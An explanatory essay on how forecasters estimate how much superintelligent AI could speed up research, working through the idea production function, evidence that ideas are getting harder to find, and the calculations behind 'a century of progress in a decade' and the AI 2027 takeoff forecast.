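# How long research would take with and without superintelligent AI, and where comparison with the past stops working

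## The two timelines and the traditional pace of research

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare two timelines for the same piece of research: how long it would take at the traditional pace, with people doing the work, and how long it would take if AI did most or all of it. For example, if a cure for some disease is 50 years away at the traditional pace, they might ask how far away it would be with superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task, including research. No AI yet fits that definition, so forecasters have to calculate the answer, starting from what economists have learned about the pace of research so far.

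The human-only timeline of an advance is the calendar time it would take if people did the research without AI help, which for the cure is 50 years. The speed-up multiplier is the number of years of progress, at the human-only pace, made in one calendar year. If the multiplier stays at 10, the cure arrives after five years. Research effort is the total research work that people and AI do in a period, counted in equivalent human researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. They measure AI's part of the research effort informally, as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution.

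### Tasks, researchers and fields

Claims that AI speeds up research can refer to three different quantities. Task speed is how quickly one piece of work, such as a program or a literature search, gets finished. Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. The rate of progress is how fast a whole field advances. AI companies have begun to report uplift among their engineers, but predicting when a cure will arrive requires knowing the rate of progress, which can differ greatly from uplift.

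Suppose a biologist works 40 hours a week, half of them writing analysis code and half running experiments. If an AI system writes the code ten times faster, the coding takes two hours instead of 20, the experiments still take 20, and the same research takes 22 hours. If the biologist fills the free time with the same mix of work, output rises by a factor of 40/22, an uplift of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, output would only double.

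If every biologist in the field had the same system, research effort would rise 1.8-fold, but the field would probably speed up by less than that. Some of the extra experiments would repeat ones that rival labs were already running. And if researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, they would reach the hard ones sooner, so part of the gain would fade with time.

### The idea production function

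Economists put both of these effects into one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the stock of technology, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the rate at which new discoveries add to the stock. (A constant in front sets the units and doesn't affect the argument.) Depending on the field, A might be the density of transistors on a chip, the yield of a cornfield or the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the equation to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from the same equation to model progress in AI.

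Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of discovery when one input rises by 1% and the other stays fixed. The exponent λ applies to research effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would discover things twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes", so λ is below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75, which they consider conservative. At that value, a hundredfold increase in research effort over a year speeds up research only about 30-fold over that year, and the biologists' 1.8-fold increase in effort would speed up their field about 1.6-fold. λ may be higher for AI, because part of the shortfall among humans may come from later recruits being less able than earlier ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that additional AI researchers need not be less able.

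The exponent β captures how much harder ideas get to find as the stock of technology grows. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, every doubling of the stock of technology, A, halves the growth rate they can sustain. If β is between 0 and 1, old knowledge is still useful, because a larger A raises the absolute number of new discoveries. But that number rises less than in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate falls.

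When β is positive, growth stays steady only if research effort rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort and write it as r. It is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. At least during steady growth, r also equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so economists can get a rough value of r from these two historical trends without estimating λ and β separately.

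### How much harder ideas have become

The best-known evidence on those trends comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. To count researchers, they mostly divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries would not look like more research. They then studied industries, products and firms for which they could measure both progress and the matching research effort.

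Computer chips are their clearest case. Chip density has doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. Nothing in that trend suggests that progress became harder, but keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk that criticizes the paper's conclusion, density grew a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

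The pattern in agriculture is similar. Yields of the main US crops grew by an average of 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. But in the online appendix (2019) to their paper, Bloom and colleagues give two estimates for each of four crops, and one of the two for cotton shows research productivity rising. Yields are also a crude measure of what farmers have learned. However, an OECD essay cites a review by the economist Matt Clancy in which broader measures of US agricultural technology also show a slowdown, one that changes in climate or pests cannot easily explain.

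For medicine, Bloom and colleagues used the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year as one measure of output. Approvals showed very little trend from 1970 to 2015, while drug companies' research effort grew by 6% a year. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007. Approvals then picked up, and by 2014 productivity was down by a factor of five from 1970. Bloom and colleagues were wary of this measure because a trivial drug counts as much as a lifesaving one. They preferred to study particular diseases, measuring output in years of life saved and effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials.

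Across the whole US economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, and productivity growth has slowed anyway.

Difficulty rises much faster in some of these cases than in others. With λ set to 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology grows. For chips that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, so each doubling of chip density raises the number of researchers needed to achieve the next doubling in the same time by about 15%. For the whole economy, the appendix lists values around 2.5, at which a doubling of productivity multiplies the required number of researchers by almost six. A forecast for "research" in general therefore depends heavily on which of these fields the advance in question resembles.

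### The traditional pace depended on more researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If a field advances at a steady percentage rate while its research effort grows that fast, its research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by research effort, must fall. Effort doubles every 17 to 18 years, and research productivity halves in the same time. After 50 years, the field has seven times as many researchers but advances at the same rate, because each contributes a seventh as much to growth. Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline across the whole US economy, where research productivity fell by 4.1% or 4.4% a year, depending on how they adjusted for researchers' wages.

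This matters for the cure that was 50 years away. If λ is 1, the idea production function has a handy property: a given advance takes a fixed total of researcher-years, however people spread them over the calendar. Fifty years of effort that grows at 4% a year add up to about 156 years of effort at today's level. So here is the same cure under three assumptions about the research workforce:

| Growth of human research effort | Human-only timeline of the cure |
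|---|---|
| 4% a year | 50 years |
| 2% a year | 71 years |
| None | 156 years |

The science is identical in each row. (With λ at 0.75, the last figure would fall to 114 years, which is still more than double.) Anyone who calls the cure "50 years away" is predicting, among other things, that the human research workforce will grow sevenfold, from the roughly ten million working researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse count today to something like 70 million. That might have happened, but populations and education budgets do not grow at 4% indefinitely, and a forecaster who expects the growth to slow should quote a longer human-only timeline.

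The human-only timeline is therefore itself a forecast, and nobody will be able to check it, because researchers already work with AI. The multiplier depends on this forecast. If superintelligence delivered the cure in five years, a forecaster who had assumed 4% growth in the workforce would report an average multiplier of 10, while one who had assumed no growth would report 31.

The human-only timeline also depends on how much history one extrapolates from. The essay *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts the finding of Bloom and colleagues but adds that people also get better at finding ideas as they gain resources and more efficient methods. It argues that, over the long run, this improvement has generally outpaced the growing difficulty. Growth has sped up over most of history, and the slowdown of the last 50 years or so is the exception. Someone who takes the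 last 50 years as the traditional pace will get a longer human-only timeline than someone who expects the older acceleration to resume.

### Objections to the measure

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as steady progress. Bloom and colleagues mostly measure output as a percentage growth rate, so a field that adds the same absolute amount each year appears to slow down. The think tank Equitable Growth, in a *Should-Read* note on an earlier version of the paper, asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The question is fair, and for some technologies it may have no good answer. But the finding that research productivity is falling does not depend entirely on that benchmark. For new drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted approvals per year, which is a less demanding standard, and research productivity still fell fivefold.

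As more people go to college, the average graduate may also be less talented than before. If so, a count based on graduate wages overstates the growth in real research effort and makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Bloom and colleagues tested this by assuming that the wage of an equally talented researcher had grown one percentage point a year faster than their data showed. The declines shrank a little but stayed large. They describe the adjustment as coarse, and Erdil and colleagues cite later work by Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that dividing by wages may still not fully correct for the difference between the average researcher and the newest one.

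*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious recent challenge. A crop yield or a productivity statistic rises only when somebody adopts an invention. If seed companies kept breeding better varieties but farmers stopped buying them, yields would stall and Bloom and colleagues would record a fall in research productivity, even though the breeders were as inventive as ever. Fort and colleagues tried to measure inventions directly by comparing US firms' patents with their R&D inputs over 45 years. Patents per unit of R&D rose on average. According to Asterisk's account of an earlier version of the paper, the average firm's ratio was up 50% since 1977, though the data are too noisy to be sure that it rose at all. Firms also produced about three times as many "breakthrough" patents per R&D dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from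 earlier patents and resembles later ones. But for a given growth in patents, firms grew less than before.

How far this overturns the older result is debatable. Patents are an unreliable measure of research, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can change the count even when the underlying research stays the same. The adoption explanation is also much less plausible for chips than for seeds, because chip density kept growing on schedule and manufacturers still needed 18 times as many researchers to achieve it.

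The dispute matters for a comparison of timelines mostly because it changes how much extra researchers would help. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) explains the difference in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the constraint is a falling return per researcher, and a vast number of AI researchers is the obvious remedy. If Fort and colleagues are right, the constraint comes later, between the invention and its effect on the economy, and more inventions may do less than expected. For the cure, it matters whether the 50 years end when a laboratory finds the molecule or when patients can take it.

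Other measures of the traditional pace of research also disagree. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five ways of measuring research productivity and notes that they do not rise and fall together. It cites Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), who describe a "production-progress gap" in which scientists' output of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century, while measures of disruption and breakthroughs have flattened.

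Even researchers who agree on a yardstick have trouble estimating the exponents, often because they cannot tell which research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, which has a good historical series, but gave up because the work behind it ranged from electric generators to LEDs and they could not assemble a matching series for effort. Erdil and colleagues had the same problem with computer chess, where one could count the few people who write the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow group can grow much faster than the broad one. Erdil and colleagues also propose a minimum test for any measure of effort: it should explain past progress better than a model with λ = 0, in which research effort makes no difference. Measures of effort often fail this test, probably because effort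 and technology have both risen so smoothly that the data contain little information about how one responds to the other. Hardly anyone takes these failures as evidence that research is useless.

Published estimates therefore vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from earlier studies that range from 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research input, the counterpart of λ, and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on existing knowledge, the counterpart of 1−β. A value above 1 for the second exponent would mean that ideas are getting easier to find. This spread may be tolerable for ordinary policy questions, where research budgets change by a few percent, but it is much less so for superintelligence. A hundredfold increase in research effort would initially speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 at the bottom of the range for λ and by a factor of 50 at the top. The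 historical record has no hundredfold jump in a year that could show which figure is closer. The chip industry, for example, took more than four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold.

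## A century of progress in a decade: from more research effort to years saved

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research effort to rise about ten-million-fold in ten years, even on conservative assumptions. Using the idea production function, they estimate that this rise would produce a century of progress in a decade.

### The last century in ten years

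MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a thought experiment in which everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925. Pilots first cross the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days.

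People would not think or negotiate ten times faster to keep up. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the US government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a different and much riskier course. Institutions also keep to fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the problem to technology advancing at its historical speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

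The thought experiment shows what a tenfold speed-up would be like to live through, but it is not evidence that one is coming. For that, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a calculation, in which "a century of progress" means the technological change that would take 100 years if productivity kept growing at 1.25% a year, an increase of about 3.5-fold. The decade begins soon after AI matches the combined research effort of humans, which they think likely within 20 years of writing.

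A century at the old pace is also a generous estimate of progress without AI, because it assumes human research effort would keep growing 4% a year, leaving the world with about 50 times as many researchers. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he doubts that the next century without AI would be as impressive as the last.

### How fast research effort could grow

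MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows 4% a year. The computing hardware available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. They multiply these two trends to estimate that 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model can run each year. They assume that research keeps a constant share of the hardware and that developers use all the gains to run more copies. They expect developers to make the models smarter as well, which could raise research effort faster.

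While AI does little of the world's research, even 25-fold growth in its contribution in a year barely changes the total. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, the same growth means that AI soon does most of the research. If AI matched the world's ten million human researchers, a year later there would be 10.4 million human researchers and AI doing the work of another 250 million.

In their conservative case, a shortage of electric power stops companies from training larger models, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Hardware for running models doubles each year and efficiency rises 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year. Over ten years that is a factor of about ten million. In the aggressive case, growth stays at 25-fold, and the total is about a hundred trillion. (Later in the paper they put the low end at ten billion, which doesn't match their own table.)

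They also describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, since 2,400% a year is 600 times 4%. This overstates the gap, because AI effort compounds heavily within the year while human effort hardly does. The equation uses continuous growth rates, which are 3.2 for AI effort (25-fold a year) and 0.04 for human effort, so the ratio is about 80. In the conservative case it is 40.

### Checking the growth rates against 2026 data

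The hardware figure has held up well. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. It also finds that the total computing power of all the chips in place has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

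Raw computing power may understate the trend, because running a model also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), took these into account and found that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold, though this is only one year's growth.

The tenfold figure for efficiency is weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse based it mainly on prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from its GPT-3.5 model. By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04 for the same number. Prices for a fixed level of performance have kept falling sharply, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that they are falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. The rate depends heavily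 on the level of performance chosen. Epoch AI found declines from ninefold to 900-fold a year across different milestones.

But a lower price can come from better software, better chips or companies cutting their margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After separating out competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed only about threefold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with estimates of roughly threefold from Epoch AI and roughly fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch's estimate, however, is for the cost of training a model, not running it.

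The 2.5-fold growth in hardware already includes better chips, so multiplying it by the fall in prices counts them twice. Price wars between AI companies also lower prices without adding any researchers. If efficiency triples each year, AI research effort grows about 7.5-fold a year, or 14-fold using Li's figure for hardware. A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports the threefold figure. It estimates that making a model twice as efficient to run takes four times as much effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, so efficiency should improve by the square root of ten, or about threefold, each year.

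So 25-fold looks too high, but the conservative fivefold is still below the current rate. It's less clear that fivefold growth could last ten years, since that requires a thousand times as much hardware for running models. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, the computing power a dollar buys rises 1.35-fold a year, or 20-fold in a decade, so annual spending would have to grow about 50-fold. Epoch AI reports that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and fifty times that is roughly 40% of what the world now produces. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that robots and automated factories would make chips and power plants much more abundant. But then their conservative case depends on an industrial transformation. It's also odd that, in this case, a shortage of power stops the growth of training runs while the hardware for running models grows a thousandfold.

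AI researchers would also have to compete with paying customers for chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a higher share in 2024. Research is therefore far from guaranteed a constant share, although a gradual decline would do little to slow growth this fast.

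### Converting effort into years

MacAskill and Moorhouse solved the idea production function numerically and published only the results. The formula below is a reconstruction, which readers can check for themselves. It starts from the percentage form of the equation, with the constant c written out:

(dA/dt)/A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by A^β shows that A^β rises in proportion to the running total of R^λ. Before AI takes over, research effort grows at 4% a year and technology grows steadily, at a rate of 0.04λ/β. This fixes the constant. If effort then grows at a continuous rate g for ten years, A^β is multiplied by

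1 + (0.04/g)(e^(10λg) − 1)

At the old pace, T years of progress would multiply A^β by e^(0.04λT). Setting the two equal gives the number of old-pace years that fit into the decade:

T = ln[1 + (0.04/g)(e^(10λg) − 1)] / (0.04λ)

If g stays at 0.04, T is 10, as it should be. For fivefold growth a year, g is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61. With λ = 1, the exponential is 5 to the tenth power, or 9.8 million. Multiplying by 0.04/1.61 gives about 243,000, whose natural logarithm is 12.4, and dividing that by 0.04 gives 310 years. This fits the "over three hundred years" that MacAskill and Moorhouse report for their conservative case.

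The exponent β no longer appears because AI and human researchers have to work through the same ideas to reach the same technology, so the growing difficulty affects both timelines equally. This is convenient because estimates of β vary widely between fields. This result depends on the assumption that technology was growing steadily beforehand.

The exponent λ does not cancel:

| λ | Years of progress if effort grows 5-fold a year for a decade | Years of progress at 25-fold a year | Rise in effort over the decade needed for a century of progress |
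|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 695 | 900-fold |
| 0.75 | 280 | 660 | 2,700-fold |
| 0.5 | 220 | 585 | 27,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 86 | 370 | 32-million-fold |
| 0.1 | 24 | 65 | 80-quadrillion-fold |

Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the years gained in the conservative case by less than a third, but it multiplies the effort needed for a century of progress by 30. The years gained are less sensitive because λ mainly affects how long the acceleration takes to build up. If effort grows fivefold a year, technology eventually advances 40 old-pace years per calendar year whatever the value of λ, because the new growth rate of effort, 1.61, is about 40 times the old rate of 0.04. The progress lost during the build-up is equivalent to 2.3 calendar years at that speed if λ is 1, and 4.6 if λ is 0.5. At low values of λ, the build-up takes up most of the decade.

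The conservative case yields a century of progress if λ is above about 0.27. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 and cite evidence from Jones and Williams that λ exceeds 0.5, both well above the threshold. But published estimates go as low as 0.10, and at that value even 25-fold growth is not enough.

Even without the doubtful hardware boom, the same formula gives about 125 years of progress in the decade. This assumes that the hardware for running models stops growing once parity is reached, that efficiency keeps rising 2.5-fold a year, and that λ is 0.75. Whether efficiency could improve that quickly on a fixed stock of chips is part of the question of AI improving AI. The argument therefore holds even if the growth rates are quite far off, provided the equation itself can be trusted.

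### Why the paper asks for only a 600-fold rise

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a century in a decade needs research effort to rise by a factor of 600 or more. At their λ of 0.75, the formula gives a factor of 2,700. Most of the difference comes from when the effort arrives. In a note, they suppose that research effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, just enough to make progress ten times as fast. Effort then grows by 40% a year, ten times the usual 4%, to keep progress at that speed. Multiplying 21.5 by ten years of 40% growth gives about 620. Researchers who arrive on the first day work for the whole decade. With smooth growth, most arrive near the end, so effort needs a larger overall increase.

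Compounding explains a smaller part of the gap. A century of 4% growth raises effort about 50-fold, and fitting that rise into a decade takes growth of 48% a year, not 40%. This increases the 620 to nearly 1,100. With only 40% growth, the decade would produce about 90 years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add in the note that, without the initial jump, effort would have to grow by around 100% a year, or about 1,000-fold in total. The formula gives only 81 years for that path at λ = 0.75, but 102 years at λ = 1. The headline result of "over three hundred years" also fits λ = 1, while λ = 0.75 gives 280. They may have used λ = 1, or counted eleven years of growth instead of ten, which would have almost the same effect. This is a guess, because they don't show their working.

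None of these corrections is large enough to change the conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment, and the conservative case still supplies a ten-million-fold increase. The conclusion is more at risk from three assumptions behind the equation.

### Can AI work replace human research?

The calculation adds AI effort to human effort as if they were interchangeable. If people still had to do some of the thinking, such as choosing problems or checking results, that work would limit total output, as the experiments did for the biologist who used AI to write code. Suppose it makes up 5% of the work. Even if AI did the other 95% instantly, researchers who spent all their time on the remainder could produce only 20 times as much. With λ at 0.75, a 20-fold jump in effort on the first day, followed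 by the usual 4% growth, gives 49 years of progress in the decade. If people had to do 1% of the work, the limit would be 83 years.

So even if AI at parity could do "almost all" research-related thinking, as MacAskill and Moorhouse put it, that may not be enough. A ten-million-fold rise in effective effort requires AI to take over every essential part of the work, or people to find ways around the parts it can't do. That is plausible for superintelligence, but much less so for AI that has only just reached parity, which is when the forecast's decade starts. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that one of the strongest arguments against a large speed-up is that AI with the full abilities of a human scientist may be a long way off, and people would remain a bottleneck until then. Another is that governments and the public might deliberately slow things down, perhaps through many small restrictions,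 much as countries have refrained from cloning people.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average across fields. Medicine could make no progress and the world could still get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and computational biology. This is a fair reply about technology as a whole, but the average can mislead. As they acknowledge in a note, a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, and its later gains then count for less. Agriculture did this and now makes up less than 1% of US output. An average of 300 years of progress could also mean 1,000 years in mathematics and 15 in the branch of medicine that matters to someone waiting for a particular cure.

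### What is an equivalent researcher?

MacAskill and Moorhouse define an equivalent researcher by results, so AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. The definition is reasonably clear up to that point, because we can at least imagine hiring ten million more scientists.

After ten years of the conservative case, however, AI would be doing the work of around 100 trillion researchers, more than 10,000 for every person alive. Nobody knows what that many human scientists would discover, so the number can't be compared with anything observable. It rests only on a count of model copies and the assumption that research effort rises in line with that count. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this assumption reasonable but say there is room for disagreement.

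The number of AI copies isn't enough to estimate research effort. Stewart describes an Epoch AI estimate that up to nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. That is almost 200 for every human researcher, but it doesn't mean research effort will soon grow 200-fold, because most of these agents would be doing other work and many would be poor researchers.

Converting output into researcher-years can be just as misleading. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to match what it did in one year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, or 15 years' work for all the researchers in the world. AlphaFold was a major achievement, but science as a whole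 did not advance by 15 years when it came out. Nobody would have spent those 300 billion hours on protein structures, because most of the structures weren't worth the price. Work that becomes nearly free tends to include a great deal that was previously not worth doing. (MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the predictions lack some of the detail that experiments provide.)

The unit can also lead to underestimates. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves with advice from four world-class players. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to illustrate that greater ability can be worth a vast number of extra people. The game also suggests that there might be no number of weaker players equivalent to a stronger one. If superintelligence had ideas that no human team would ever reach, no number of human researchers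 would be equivalent to it, and a forecast based on counting copies would be too low.

### From 4% growth to 400%

Economists estimated λ from periods in which research effort grew by a few percent a year. The conservative case applies that estimate to growth of 400% a year, sustained for a decade. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the equation assumes that λ is the same for any number of researchers. If λ is 0.75, every doubling of effort speeds up research by 68%, whether the world goes from ten million researchers to 20 million or from 50 trillion to 100 trillion.

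There is no strong reason to expect that. Researchers would presumably start with the work that is easiest to divide up. More of the remaining work would then consist of steps that have to follow one another, so additional researchers would add less and less. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe in a note a version of the equation that behaves this way, which the economist Phil Trammell suggested to them. It replaces the power R^λ with a logarithm, so that each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the rate of progress instead of multiplying it. They choose the units so that both versions respond equally to a small increase in effort today.

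Under the original equation, a ten-million-fold increase makes research at any given level of technology about 180,000 times faster. Under Trammell's version, it makes research 13 times faster, even if ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that on this version the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas do get harder to find.

Progress would also reach 13 times its old speed only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, the logarithmic version gives about 70 years' worth of progress at today's growth rate over the decade. If ideas also get harder to find at the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse assume elsewhere, this falls to about 38 years. The original equation gave 280 years with the same starting point and growth in effort.

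The historical record can't show which version is right, because research effort has grown too slowly and smoothly to distinguish a weak response to extra researchers from a rapid increase in difficulty. The two versions would be easier to tell apart if research effort in some field grew fivefold within a year or two, before the difficulty had changed much. The original equation predicts that the field would then advance 3.3 times as fast, and the logarithmic one predicts 2.2 times.

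## Dividing human-only years by a speed-up multiplier

MacAskill and Moorhouse started with the growth of research effort and calculated how many years of progress would fit into a decade. The best-known forecast for AI research instead starts with the years people would need for an advance and divides them by a multiplier, as in the example of the cure.

The forecast is part of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by December. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the calculation in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). They suppose that in March 2027 a company builds an AI that codes better than its best engineers, and they estimate how long the company would then need to reach superintelligence without extra hardware. All the progress would have to come from better algorithms and training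 data. Their median estimate is about a year.

### The milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide that year into three stages, bounded by four milestones. One milestone is a superhuman coder, which does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 copies of it per human researcher on 5% of its computing power. Another milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard for all of AI research, including "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

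The gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the company's best researcher is twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers. These gaps are ratios, so if the best researcher were three times as good as the median one, this AI would be nine times as good as the best. Superintelligence requires a similar lead over the best professionals in each field, in every cognitive task.

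The multiplier in the table is how much faster software improves with that AI than without it. Brackets give 80% intervals.

| Milestone | Median date | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 15% chance of 0 years; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
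| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

"Human-only" here means that the company has the new AI but may not use it to do research, and that neither its staff nor its hardware grows. Real AI companies expand quickly. Lifland guessed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that Anthropic's research staff has been growing threefold a year or more. So the 95 years are closer to the 156 years that the cure takes with a constant workforce, and are not a prediction of what would happen if governments banned AI from doing research.

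### From years to months

Lifland told AXRP that human-only years can be divided by a speed-up multiplier because people and AI face the same diminishing returns, which is also why β dropped out of the calculation for compressing a century into a decade.

The multiplier changes during each stage, however. Dividing the 19 years by 25 gives nine months, and dividing them by 250 gives four weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier grow exponentially between the two values, so that it reaches about 79 when half the work is done. If H is the human-only time and the multiplier rises from m0 to m1, adding up the time spent on each small piece of work gives

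calendar time = H × (1/m0 − 1/m1) / ln(m1/m0)

For the 19 years, the bracket is 0.04 − 0.004 = 0.036 and the logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so the result is 0.30 years, or 3.6 months. For the 95 years, the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000 and the result is 0.16 years, or about two months. Both results match the medians from the forecast's simulation. For the first stage, the calculation gives 4.8 months if people would take four years, but the 15% chance that the stage takes no time lowers the median to about four months.

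The published medians fit the formula above, so the simulation's multiplier evidently depends on the share of the work completed. The forecast describes the multiplier as rising "over time", but if it rose exponentially with calendar time, the two later stages would take only 2.3 and 1.4 months.

These medians add up to a little over nine months, while the table gives 13 months from the coder to superintelligence. The two figures are compatible because each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and the median total for several such stages in a row is longer than the sum of their medians.

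Research that would take humans alone a year takes about five weeks in the first stage, six days in the second and 15 hours in the third. The 95-year figure therefore has little effect on the median forecast. Even if the true figure were five times as high, the last stage would take less than ten months.

### Where the estimates came from

The four-year figure rests on a judgement about what a superhuman coder might lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first one would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25% chance that it would need only new training tasks, which would take people about two years to build. They split the remaining 60% equally between tasks that need much more computing power and an unsolved scientific problem, each of which would take about five years. For the scientific problem, they looked at game-playing AI, which took about a decade to go from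 AlphaGo to EfficientZero, and concluded that such barriers take years but not decades.

They got the 19 years by extrapolation. They estimated that people will have put about ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, into AI by the time it matches the company's median researcher, and that matching the best researcher would take another five years (1 to 25). That raises the total by half, from 10 to 15. The next milestone is twice as large a step, so the total has to rise by half two more times, to 22.5 and then to almost 34, which takes another 19 years. For superintelligence, they assumed a further step one and a half times as large as that one, which takes 80 years with median inputs and 95 in their full simulation.

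The multiplier of 5 for the coder comes from multiplying several guesses. Even if coding became 100 times faster, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. But they could concentrate the company's hardware on one project at a time (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer runs (1.2 to 2) and test more in each run (1.1 to 1.5). Kokotajlo and Lifland subtracted a little because identical copies share blind spots. The result was 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

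The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it "feels too high". They used surveys instead. If everyone at the company worked 30 times as fast, each hour of work would have a thirtieth of the computing power behind it. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of their usual computing power would slow them to 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for the leading companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth, which gives 30 × 22%, or about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, and a factor of about 8.) They multiplied by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gave a multiplier of 26.

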